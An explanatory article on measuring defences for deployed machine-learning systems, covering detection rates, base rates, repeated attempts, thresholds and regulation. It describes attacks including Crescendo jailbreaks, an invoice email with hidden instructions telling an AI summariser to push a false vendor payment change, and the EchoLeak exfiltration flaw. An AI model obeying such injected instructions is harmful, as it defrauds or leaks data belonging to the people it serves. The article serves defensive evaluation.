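# Adversarial defence for production machine-learning systems: detection rates, red-team targets and how to measure them

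## Attacks on deployed models and the terms used to measure defences

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way machine-learning systems learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. An organisation trains the model on data and then deploys it to process live inputs, such as photographs, emails or customers' questions, and people or other programs act on the outputs. Outsiders supply many of those inputs and sometimes part of the training data, so an attacker can often do harm without breaking into any computer. Owners commonly add a detector, which inspects traffic and raises an alarm at a likely attack, and they may set a target for it, such as detecting 95 percent of attacks. How useful that target is depends on which attacks they count and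 what happens after the alarm.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of the field, numbered AI 100-2. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. An availability attack makes the service unusable, an integrity attack makes its outputs serve the attacker, and a privacy attack leaks confidential information about the model or its data. For generative models, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, where the attacker gets round the owner's limits on what the model will produce. The taxonomy does not cover conventional attacks on the surrounding servers and networks.

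Vassilev and colleagues trace the study of attacks on machine-learning models to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to 2004, when papers by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek showed that altered messages could mislead the simple classifiers then used in spam filters. Attacks on training data followed, against worm detection in 2006 and spam classification in 2008. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to search for misleading inputs by following the model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes as the input changes). One of them, Szegedy and colleagues, showed that deep neural networks for classifying images were easy to fool. Large language models later made another kind of attack possible, because they receive the owner's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved document as one sequence of text. No reliable mechanism enforces a boundary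 between these parts, Ariel Fogel of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project told a conference in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Attacks on agents, which are language models connected to tools, can do more harm because they can set off a chain of actions rather than only produce a bad answer.

### Five attacks

| Common name | NIST name and identifier | What the attacker needs |
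|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Evasion, NISTAML.022 | Control of an input to the deployed model |
| Poisoned training data | Data poisoning, NISTAML.013 | Control of part of the training data |
| Model extraction | Model extraction, NISTAML.031 | Permission to send queries |
| Jailbreak | Direct prompting attack, NISTAML.018 | Permission to send queries |
| Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015 | Control of something the model will read |

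(A notice on the web page for NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports an error on the page where the index of identifiers begins, so anyone copying them into a risk register should check them against the body of the document.)

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misreads it, though a person would usually still read it correctly. Eykholt and colleagues evaded a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. Criminals tend to use cruder methods. Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. Vassilev and colleagues report that the attackers had used simple image edits and no mathematical optimisation. Testing a detector only on algorithm-generated attacks may therefore miss weaknesses to simple edits like these.

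Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail in several large campaigns to corrupt its spam classifier, hoping that later malicious mail would get past it. This could work because the classifier kept learning from newly received messages.

Model extraction works through repeated queries. In NIST's definition, the attacker wants the model's architecture and parameters, the numbers set by training. In the looser commercial version, the attacker wants the model's abilities, and so collects a strong model's answers and trains another model on them. This technique, called distillation, also has many legitimate uses. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the AI laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax drew more than 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent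 accounts. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, and any one of them may look like an ordinary customer's question. By September, three US security agencies were warning of such campaigns by six China-based firms, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The natural unit to count for this attack is the account or the campaign. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) uses a different measure, the amount of data harvested, and reports early evidence that new methods have cut it by around 90 to 99 percent.

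A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets around the restrictions on a model's output. In the Crescendo attack, the user leads the model step by step to the restricted answer through a conversation of seemingly benign messages. Its inventors first did this by hand and then automated it with a second language model. A detector that scores each message separately may not flag any of them.

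In an indirect prompt injection, the victim is normally the user. A third party plants instructions in a web page, document or email, and the model treats them as instructions to follow. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a case described by the security company Barracuda, in which an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the AI that summarised it. The AI was to add a false priority action, a change to a vendor's payment details, which would nudge an employee into wiring money to the attacker. An injection can also leak data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot found by researchers at Aim Security. One email from outside could make the assistant fetch other organisational data and encode it in a request visible to the attacker, without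 the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no exploitation against customers.

### What the attacker knows

A claim about a defence needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. The usual scale for the attacker's knowledge runs from white-box attacks, where the attacker has full access to the model and its training data, to black-box attacks, where the attacker can at most send queries. Grey-box attacks lie between the two, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

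Black-box attacks differ in what the model returns to the attacker. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's numerical confidence and can tell whether a small change has helped. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final label and must search for the point at which it changes. Hiding the scores makes attacks harder but does not prevent them. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, use full access to it to develop attacks, and then try them on the real target.

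Attackers' access does not always fit on one scale. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) reports a public contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. Participants could not see the assistant's replies, which an ordinary black-box attacker can. But the organisers told them how the defences worked, gave feedback on which parts of each attack had succeeded, and let them try as often as they liked. Unlimited attempts may well make an attacker who sees little of the model more dangerous than one who sees more but can try only once.

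A static test replays a fixed list of attacks collected before the evaluation. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test, so the same email can be adaptive against one system and static against another. After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed its attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Fewer than 5 percent of attacks had succeeded against it on existing benchmarks, which rely on a small stock of templates, but 32 percent of the contest attacks did. This was still a static test, because nobody had written the contest attacks with SecAlign in mind. An attacker who could revise the same emails against SecAlign could succeed more often. Research defences have a long record of passing weak tests and then failing against stronger attacks.

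### The email assistant and the two-by-two table

Suppose a company runs an email assistant that reads 1,000,000 messages from outside every day, 100 of which carry an indirect prompt injection. These figures are invented because nobody knows the true frequency (Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it described was). The attacker can send email but cannot see what the assistant writes, and wants the assistant to leak confidential data or misstate a payment. Prevalence, the share of traffic that is an attack, is 0.01 percent in this example.

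A detector gives each message a score and flags those above a threshold. Every message is either an attack or harmless, and the detector either flags it or does not, which makes four groups. If the detector flags 95 percent of attacks and 1 percent of harmless messages, a day looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
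| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The top row gives the detection rate (also called recall or the true-positive rate), 95/100 or 95 percent, and the miss rate, 5/100 or 5 percent, which always add up to 100 percent. The second row gives the false-alarm rate, 9,999/999,900 or 1 percent. Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, comes from the first column and is 95/10,094, or 0.94 percent. Someone who investigates every alarm will open about 106 messages for each attack found.

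Prevalence explains why a detector with such respectable rates gives such poor alarms. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate each concern a single row, so a change in the number of attacks does not by itself alter them. Precision mixes the rows. Writing D for the detection rate, F for the false-alarm rate and p for prevalence,

precision = D·p / (D·p + F·(1 − p)).

If 10,000 of the million messages were attacks, the same detector would have a precision of 49 percent. With only 100 attacks, the company would have to cut false alarms to about one in 10,500 harmless messages for half the alarms to be real. Abdelnabi and colleagues calibrated the classifiers in their contest to keep the false-alarm rate below 5 percent, which is sensible for an experiment, but a 5 percent rate would give this company almost 50,000 false alarms a day.

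Plain accuracy, the share of messages the detector classifies correctly, is of no use here because a detector that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 99.99 percent but catches no attacks.

### Why attack success rate differs from the miss rate

The company cares less about flags than about leaked data and misdirected payments. Attack success rate measures those: it is the share of attack goals that attackers achieve against the whole system, under a stated number of attempts. It is tempting to read it off the table as 5 percent, one minus the detection rate. That would be right if every missed attack succeeded and every flagged attack failed, and neither need hold. Let u be the share of unflagged attacks that reach their goal, and h the share of flagged attacks that reach it anyway. Then, for one attempt per attack,

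attack success rate = (1 − D)·u + D·h.

Suppose the assistant falls for one unflagged attack in five. If the assistant never sees flagged messages, h is zero and one of the day's 100 attacks succeeds. If the detector only files a report while the assistant carries on, and one in ten of the 95 flagged attacks succeeds before anyone reads the report, that adds 9.5 successful attacks on average. The attack success rate is then 10.5 percent, about twice the miss rate, even though the detector hasn't changed.

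In the contest's first phase, about 362,000 of roughly 371,000 submissions reached the assistant. The defences failed to detect 180,000 of these, about half, but only 3,000 of the undetected submissions made the assistant send the right content to the right address, less than 1 percent of all submissions. Of the 183,000 that the defences did detect, 21,400 had produced the complete forbidden action. These were scored as failures because the contest counted detection as a block. There would have been about eight times as many successes if the detectors had only logged the submissions.

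The detection rate in those counts also depends on the denominator. It is about 50 percent for all submissions that reached the assistant and 88 percent for the 24,400 that could make the assistant do what the attacker wanted. Both figures pool 40 combinations of model, defence and task, so neither is the rate for a single detector. Detected attacks were about seven times as likely to have worked as undetected ones, which Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the goal.

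An attack can fail even when there is hardly any defence to detect it. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret file by email from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, whose prompt contained a few lines of security instructions. More than 6,000 emails arrived and the secret never leaked. The result is encouraging but limited, because the assistant was instructed not to reply, and attackers could not probe it over a long exchange as they might elsewhere.

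*Prismata* (2026), which presents a defence for web-browsing agents, notes that an attack may fail even when the defence has not removed the injected text, because the agent sometimes ignores it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) adds that an agent may appear to resist an injection only because following it takes too much work, so a more capable agent could still follow it. *ceLLMate* (2025), a design for confining browser agents, takes the agent's behaviour out of the test by replacing the injection with a script that carries out the attacker's steps directly, then checks whether the confinement stops them.

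Attack success rates depend on the definition of success. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses WASP, a benchmark of 21 attacker goals on imitation GitLab and Reddit sites, and counts an attack as successful once it diverts the agent from the user's task, whether or not it achieves the attacker's goal. This cautious definition gives a success rate at least as high as counting only completed goals.

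Late detection is also a problem. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* announced the end of an effort to extract the company's models' protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. The earliest activity OpenAI observed dated from the first week of July. A tally of campaigns would count this one as detected, even though the operators kept whatever they had already collected.

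Attack success rates can be much higher when measured per team than per attempt, because teams can try repeatedly. In the contest's first phase, fewer than one submission in a hundred succeeded. But on the task of stealing a profit forecast from another email, 60 percent of the teams that tried eventually succeeded against GPT-4o-mini protected by a text classifier. With all the defences combined, about 17 percent did.

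## Turning a 95 percent target into a claim that can be tested

Nobody can test a target of detecting 95 percent of attacks until its owner specifies what counts as one attack, which attackers the target covers, how soon the detector must raise the alarm and how many false alarms are acceptable. Two teams could make these choices differently, test the same detector on the same traffic and report very different rates without either making a mistake.

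### What counts as one attack

The email assistant from the previous section receives 1,000 attack messages over ten days. Suppose ten attackers send them, using a total of three techniques, and the detector flags 950. The 50 missed messages may all come from one attacker, the only one using a technique the detector cannot recognise, or five may come from each attacker.

| What the owner counts | All misses from one attacker | Five misses per attacker |
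|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 95% | 95% |
| Attackers flagged at least once | 90% | 100% |
| Attackers who got nothing through | 90% | 0% |
| Attack families flagged at least once | 67% | 100% |

If one message is enough to leak a file, the third row is the relevant one, and there the same 95 percent can mean that the detector stopped nine attackers in ten or none at all. If the company wants to close the accounts of people who attack it, the second row is relevant. The fourth row gives some idea of how the detector would do if the attackers all switched to the technique that works. For an attack spread over a conversation, such as Crescendo, counting messages makes little sense, and the natural unit is the whole attempt.

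Duplicates cause a similar problem in test sets. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits a defence for a common standard that connects models to tools. One configuration detected 94.77 percent of the malicious records, with a false-alarm rate of 11.70 percent. But it detected only 86.20 percent of the original attacks, compared with 97.01 percent of the transformed copies and 99.88 percent of the synthetic records. On the 1,255 distinct texts left after removing wrapped and duplicate records, its detection rate was 85.84 percent and its false-alarm rate was 21.13 percent. These last two rates are a better guide to how it would handle attacks collected elsewhere, but they may still be too favourable because the developers had access to the collection while building the defence.

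### What repeated attempts do to a 5 percent miss rate

An attacker who needs only one message to get through can keep trying. If the detector misses each message with probability m, and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one miss in n tries = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

At a miss rate of 5 percent, an attacker has a 51 percent chance of getting through at least once in 14 tries and a 90 percent chance in 45. Cutting the miss rate to 1 percent raises the number of tries needed for about the same chances to 69 and 230, but an automated attacker can send 230 emails in a few minutes.

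An attack message that goes undetected may still fail, so the formula for successful attacks needs the success rate per try in place of m. In the earlier example, where the assistant never sees flagged messages, that rate is 1 percent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that, at the same rate, the chance of at least one success is about 60 percent after 90 tries and 98 percent after 400. Two tests of one system can therefore report 1 percent and 98 percent if they allow different numbers of tries. More tries also give the judge, which decides whether an attack worked, more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly counts 1 percent of failed tries as successes, and judges 50 tries per goal, would report success on about 39.5 percent of goals even if every attack had failed.

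If the defender closes an account at the first alarm, each new account gives the attacker a 5 percent chance of getting a message through before closure, so the attacker needs 20 accounts on average. How serious an obstacle that is depends on what an account costs. Email addresses are nearly free, and the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described used about 24,000 accounts.

Those campaigns also show that repetition can help the defender. They averaged roughly 670 exchanges per account because the operators needed a large volume of answers. If a detector flagged only 1 percent of such exchanges, independently, it would flag 99.9 percent of the accounts at least once. A detection rate of 1 percent per message could therefore be enough against bulk copying, though it would be useless against a single injected email.

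Honest customers also send many messages. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per message, a customer who sends 670 harmless messages has a 49 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Closing accounts at the first alarm would therefore shut out about half of the heaviest honest users. False alarms also accumulate within long documents. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that splits a document into overlapping windows and flags the document if any window scores above the threshold. By the paper's calculation, a 1 percent false-alarm rate per window becomes 98 percent per document for a 2,000-word text with 402 windows. To keep the rate at 1 percent per document, the detector could flag only about one harmless window in 40,000, if the windows were independent.

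A company can compromise by closing an account only after a second alarm. Suppose it still blocks every flagged message, and the attacker keeps sending until one gets through or the account closes. Compared with closing at the first alarm, the attacker's chance of success per account rises from 5 to 9.75 percent, and the average number of accounts needed falls from 20 to about 10. But an honest customer who sends ten messages at a 1 percent false-alarm rate has a 0.4 percent chance of losing the account instead of 9.6 percent. For most businesses this seems worthwhile, as long as one successful attack does limited damage.

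### Where independence fails

All these figures assume that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real tries often break that assumption, which helps the attacker in some cases but not in others.

Many detectors give the same text the same score every time, so a flagged message will be flagged again if it is resent, and 14 tries must be 14 different messages. The model behind the detector may be less consistent. More than 800 people made nearly 330,000 attempts in a month-long challenge run by the security company Pangea. BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that about one attempt in ten got past basic defences, and that a failed attempt could succeed later with identical wording.

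Some goals are also much harder than others. If the success rate averages 5 percent per try because attempts at half the goals succeed 10 percent of the time and attempts at the other half never do, attackers will have achieved 39 percent of the goals after 14 tries at each, not 51 percent, and they will never achieve more than half. With a given average and no learning, unequal goals always leave attackers with fewer successes than the simple formula predicts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this pattern in mathematics problems and jailbreaks. For any single problem, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially as tries increase. Averaged over all the problems, success often improves much more slowly, following a power law, because enough very hard problems remain. The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which lacked these very hard jailbreaks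 and did not follow the power law.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who finds a technique that the detector cannot recognise can keep using it, so one miss makes the next far more likely. This may partly explain why whole teams did so much better than single submissions in the email contest. Defenders also learn, and may block the technique once somebody notices it.

The formula is therefore a planning tool. Measuring what 45 tries achieve against a particular system requires a red-team test in which attackers make 45 tries and the testers count the goals they reach. That measurement has its own target.

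### The attacker and the deadline

The threat model should include the number of tries, the cost of accounts and what the attacker can see. Published tests differ considerably in these details. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, test prompt-injection detectors against an attacker who draws messages from six kinds of injection, gets no feedback and never adapts to the detector. They count an attack as successful if the detector lets it pass, whatever the main model then does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, assume that the attacker controls what an agent's tools return, has no access to the model or the detector, and also does not adapt. These assumptions are reasonable for an experiment, but a 95 percent rate obtained under them applies to attackers who have equally little information and do not adapt.

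Detection can prevent harm only if the alarm comes in time to stop it. Abbasi and colleagues score the record of each session after it has finished, and state that their detection rate counts hijacked sessions identified afterwards, not harmful actions prevented. That measure suits an audit. For the email assistant, a leak is final as soon as the message leaves the company, so the alarm has to come before the assistant acts. If the company holds new payments for a day, an alarm six hours after a false change to a vendor's bank details can still save the money. The target could sensibly set a separate alarm deadline for each goal.

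Waiting after an alarm usually brings more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the problem that attackers are so rare among a computer system's users that a user who sets off an alarm may still be more likely to be legitimate. Acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless, so the paper analyses policies for waiting before responding. The two-alarm rule above is a crude policy of this kind. Waiting does little harm when someone is copying a model over several weeks, but an injected email may do its damage the first time it is read.

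### How many false alarms the owner can afford

Detection rate alone can rank a worse detector above a better one, since a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100 percent. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports that Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M detected 90 percent of malicious inputs but also flagged 69 percent of the harmless ones. A classifier from ProtectAI detected 88.8 percent of malicious inputs and flagged only 7 percent of the harmless ones.

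For the email assistant's daily traffic, at 95 percent detection, the false-alarm rate has these consequences:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real attacks flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 95 | 90% |

If a person needs five minutes to check an alarm, checking the alarms in the top row takes about 105 people working eight-hour days, the second row 11 and the third row two.

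People find this hard to believe because they tend to judge an alarm by the quality of the test and ignore how rare the event is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

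Axelsson then applies the idea to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 0.002 percent of the records come from intrusions. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. At that false-alarm rate, lowering the detection rate from 100 to 70 percent reduces the share of real alarms only from 66 to about 58 percent, so false alarms matter far more here than missed intrusions. Even 100 false alarms a day would mean that only about 2 percent of alarms were real. Axelsson recommends judging false alarms against the number of intrusions the owner expects, not against the number of harmless events that could trigger them.

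Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, and turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most operators would lose all faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false. If that holds for the email company, even the third row of the table is about the limit of what its staff will take seriously. Staff might tolerate a higher share of false alarms if software checked the alarms first, but the software's own mistakes would then count towards the miss rate.

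Vendors usually report precision from test sets that contain far more attacks than real traffic does. In the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the mixed test sets, and none varied that share. NeuralTrust, which sells a jailbreak detector, reports 97.6 percent precision, 92 percent detection and a 2.3 percent false-alarm rate on 21,600 test inputs, half of which were attacks. If the detection and false-alarm rates were the same for the email assistant, precision would be 0.4 percent. When Shire and Kim make the same adjustment for their best detector, its precision falls from 89.3 percent with one attack in ten inputs to 7 percent with one in a thousand.

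The false-alarm limit also has to specify which harmless traffic it applies to. At its standard threshold, that same detector flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless inputs in the ordinary test set, but 31 percent of harmless prompts that people had written about security, system instructions and related subjects. A company whose security staff discuss prompt injection by email would see a rate between those figures, depending on how much of this mail it gets. Adding 419 harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data cut false alarms on similar hand-written examples from 48 percent to 0.1 percent, but the rate on prompts from public collections stayed at 31 percent. So a low false-alarm rate on a vendor's own difficult examples may not carry over to a customer's mail.

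### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold. Every curve runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the opposite corner where it flags everything. A detector that flags at random lies on the straight line between those corners.

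Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, called AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The area covers every threshold, including many that no owner would use. One detector tested by Abbasi and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a threshold meant to detect 80 percent of attacks, it detected 77 percent and flagged 19 percent of harmless sessions. If 2 percent of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for each real one. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that were attacks, also depended on the mix of harmless sessions, ranging from 11.7 percent if all of them were ordinary to 3.9 percent if all were chosen to look suspicious.

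An owner who knows roughly what mistakes cost can choose a point on the curve. Let M be the cost of a missed attack and A the cost of a false alarm. With D, F and p as in the precision formula, the expected cost per message is

p·(1 − D)·M + (1 − p)·F·A.

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the increase in D divided by the increase in F is greater than (1 − p)·A / (p·M).

Suppose a successful injection costs the email company $40,000 and one in five missed injections succeeds, so M, the average cost of a miss, is $8,000. Checking a false alarm costs $4. The ratio is then about 5, so another 0.1 percentage point of false alarms is worth accepting only if it raises the detection rate by at least half a percentage point. A threshold with 95 percent detection and 1 percent false alarms would cost about $80,000 a day, while one with 92 percent detection and 0.1 percent false alarms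 would cost about $68,000, so insisting on 95 percent would waste $12,000 a day. But if a successful injection cost $400,000, the first threshold would cost $440,000 a day and the second $644,000, so the company should choose the first and accept the extra false alarms.

NeuralTrust's figures for a real detector illustrate a similar point. Moving from its strictest to its loosest published threshold raises detection from 91.2 to 92.5 percent and false alarms from 2.1 to 2.7 percent. For the email assistant, this change would each day catch 1.3 more attacks and produce about 6,000 more false alarms. It would be worthwhile only if a missed attack did more than about 4,600 times as much harm as a false alarm.

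The cost formula assumes that somebody investigates each alarm properly, but tired people facing a long queue of false alarms will not. The company may therefore need a fixed limit on alarms, even where the formula would justify more. If the company blocks flagged messages automatically, A is instead the cost of losing a legitimate message. Shire and Kim note that a person can sometimes rephrase a request that a model has refused, whereas a message blocked by a filter never reaches the model.

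Testers have to fix the detector's threshold before the test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports detection at a 1 percent false-alarm rate and acknowledges that choosing the threshold on the same harmless inputs used for the evaluation favours the detectors, because a company deploying one would have to choose beforehand. In *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation, Goehausen and Sousa complain that published results often use a different, undisclosed threshold for each dataset. They chose a single threshold for all 16 of their benchmarks, with false alarms of at most 1 percent. Fixing the threshold also shows how much worse it can perform on new data. Another detector in the study by Abbasi and colleagues flagged 80 percent of the attacks in its training data but 68 percent of those in the test at the same threshold.

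The owner also can't reuse a threshold when the detector changes. Shire and Kim trained one model five times with different random starting points and chose each threshold by the same rule. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Performance was similar each time, so the variation did no harm in their experiment, but a company that retrained its detector and kept the old threshold could get very different false-alarm and detection rates.

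With these choices made, the target for the email assistant might read as follows:

> Attackers can send the company email but cannot see the assistant's output or the detector's score. The detector flags at least 95 percent of the messages containing their planted instructions before the assistant acts on them. It flags at most 0.01 percent of the company's ordinary harmless mail at the same threshold, which is fixed before the test.

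That gives about 195 alarms a day, enough work for two people. The target still covers only the detector, so the company needs a second one for the whole system, such as a limit on the share of goals that attackers reach in 45 tries. Testers could then show that the company had missed either target, subject to sampling error.

### A 95 percent standard in China and no number in the EU

A 95 percent figure appears in China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which sets basic safety requirements for public services that generate text, images, audio or video. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. In the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the figure is in Appendix B, which describes assessment methods and is labelled "for Reference".

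The assessor needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank and tests the model on them. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample and at most 5 percent of the second. With exactly 300 questions in each sample, it may answer up to 15 that it should have refused and refuse up to 15 that it should have answered.

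This measures refusal of questions from a known bank, not detection of attacks. A model can refuse a plainly worded forbidden question but answer it after a jailbreak, and it can refuse without any detector raising an alarm. The standard requires the banks to be updated at least once a month, which keeps the questions current but doesn't adapt them to a particular model's defences. The limit on wrongful refusals is useful because it stops a model from passing by refusing everything, but it doesn't estimate the false-alarm rate in ordinary use. The questions that the model should answer have to cover subjects such as China's political system, beliefs, ethnicity, gender and health, where wrongful refusals are presumably more common than in everyday requests, such as for recipes.

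Elsewhere, the standard requires providers to monitor inputs continuously to prevent injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks, but it sets no numerical target for detection. The assessor checks for a monitoring system, a detection plan and logs, so a provider could pass that part of the assessment with a detector that misses most attacks. The Standardization Administration of China does count by user in one place. It requires providers to announce that they will take measures such as suspending service for people who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy information. Each provider decides how many times is too many, and would have to work out a trade-off like the one between one and two alarms.

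The EU sets no detection rate. The AI Act's *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. The systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Their technical protections must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Providers must declare accuracy levels and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but the article does not similarly require them to publish a detection rate for attacks.

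These duties, set out in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that Annex III lists as high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for those connected with the regulated products in Annex I. An ordinary email assistant may fall into neither group. The article also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in these provisions and intend their analysis to inform the technical standards and benchmarks. For now, a provider would have to explain why its chosen level, whether 80, 95 or 99.9 percent, is appropriate to the risks.

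### Whether 95 percent is good enough

Companies that sell detectors have been more willing to give numbers. Mindgard, itself a security vendor, notes that some competitors report detection accuracy of 95 to 98 percent or more, and asks which attacks their tests used, whether those attacks adapted to the defence and whether the tests measured false alarms. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff objects that vendors promising 99 percent usually test on a fixed set of prompts, which covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

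The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, makes the more basic objection that 95 percent is too low even if the figure is true. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) writes that "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade". He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a search box and the website runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Willison argues that these queries give complete protection when used correctly, and that a programmer who makes a mistake can restore that protection by fixing it. If the defence worked only 99 percent of the time, no system that relied on such databases would be safe.

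The arithmetic of repeated attempts supports this. An attacker who can easily try again will soon get past a detector that misses 5 percent of attacks, and would get past one that misses 1 percent not long after. Comparing a detector with a defence that removes a whole class of attack is also fair, where such a defence exists. For a language model that has to read and act on strangers' emails, no equivalent of the parameterised query gives complete protection while still letting the assistant do everything its owner wants.

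The usual reply is that the right figure depends on how much harm a miss does and what other defences stand behind the detector. In the running example, 95 percent detection leaves one successful injection a day, or 365 a year. Raising detection to 99 percent would leave 73. Suppose instead that every injection aims at a payment, and the company keeps the 95 percent detector but telephones vendors to confirm any change of bank details. If those calls stop 98 percent of the remaining frauds, about seven a year succeed. The calls stop more fraud than the better detector would, and they add no false alarms to the detector's queue. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* similarly argues that agents need several levels of protection between themselves, their data and other agents.

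Multiplying the failure rates of two defences is valid only if they fail independently, and two language models that check the same email may well miss the same attack. Phoning the vendor on a known number is a more independent check because the attacker's text cannot change what the vendor says. Average losses can also mislead when damage varies widely between incidents. A company may be able to tolerate seven small frauds a year but might not survive a single leak of its customer database.

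Willison agrees with the case for other layers and relies mainly on them. He endorses designs in which an agent that has read untrusted text can no longer take any consequential action, so an undetected attack does little harm. One such design has the model plan its actions before it reads the text. An injected instruction might then corrupt the wording of an email but could not change the recipient. After 2,000 people failed to extract the secret from Irarrázaval's assistant, Willison (2026) agreed that training had made injections much harder, but he still advised against deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

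For an assistant that only sorts mail into folders, 95 percent detection may be more than the company needs. If the assistant can send confidential files to any address, the company would do better to remove that ability or require a person's approval than to debate whether the detector should reach 95 or 99 percent.

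## Choosing detectors and knowing what each can see

If the company decides that its assistant must still be able to send files, it will probably want a detector, and there are about a dozen kinds to choose from. Each computes a score from one kind of evidence, such as the wording of a message, the activity inside the model or the similarity between new queries and earlier ones. An attack that leaves no trace in that evidence will get past the detector at any useful threshold.

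An owner can also try to make the model give the right answer despite the attack. In *When Not to Classify*, Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) judge whether this is worthwhile by who supplied the input and who receives the answer. If an honest person sends a picture and somebody tampers with it in transit, a correct answer still helps the sender. If the attacker supplied the picture and nobody else will get the answer, a correct answer is useless and an alarm helps the owner more. With the email assistant, the attacker writes the message but an employee reads the summary, so the company wants both an alarm and a correct summary.

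### Unusual features inside an image classifier

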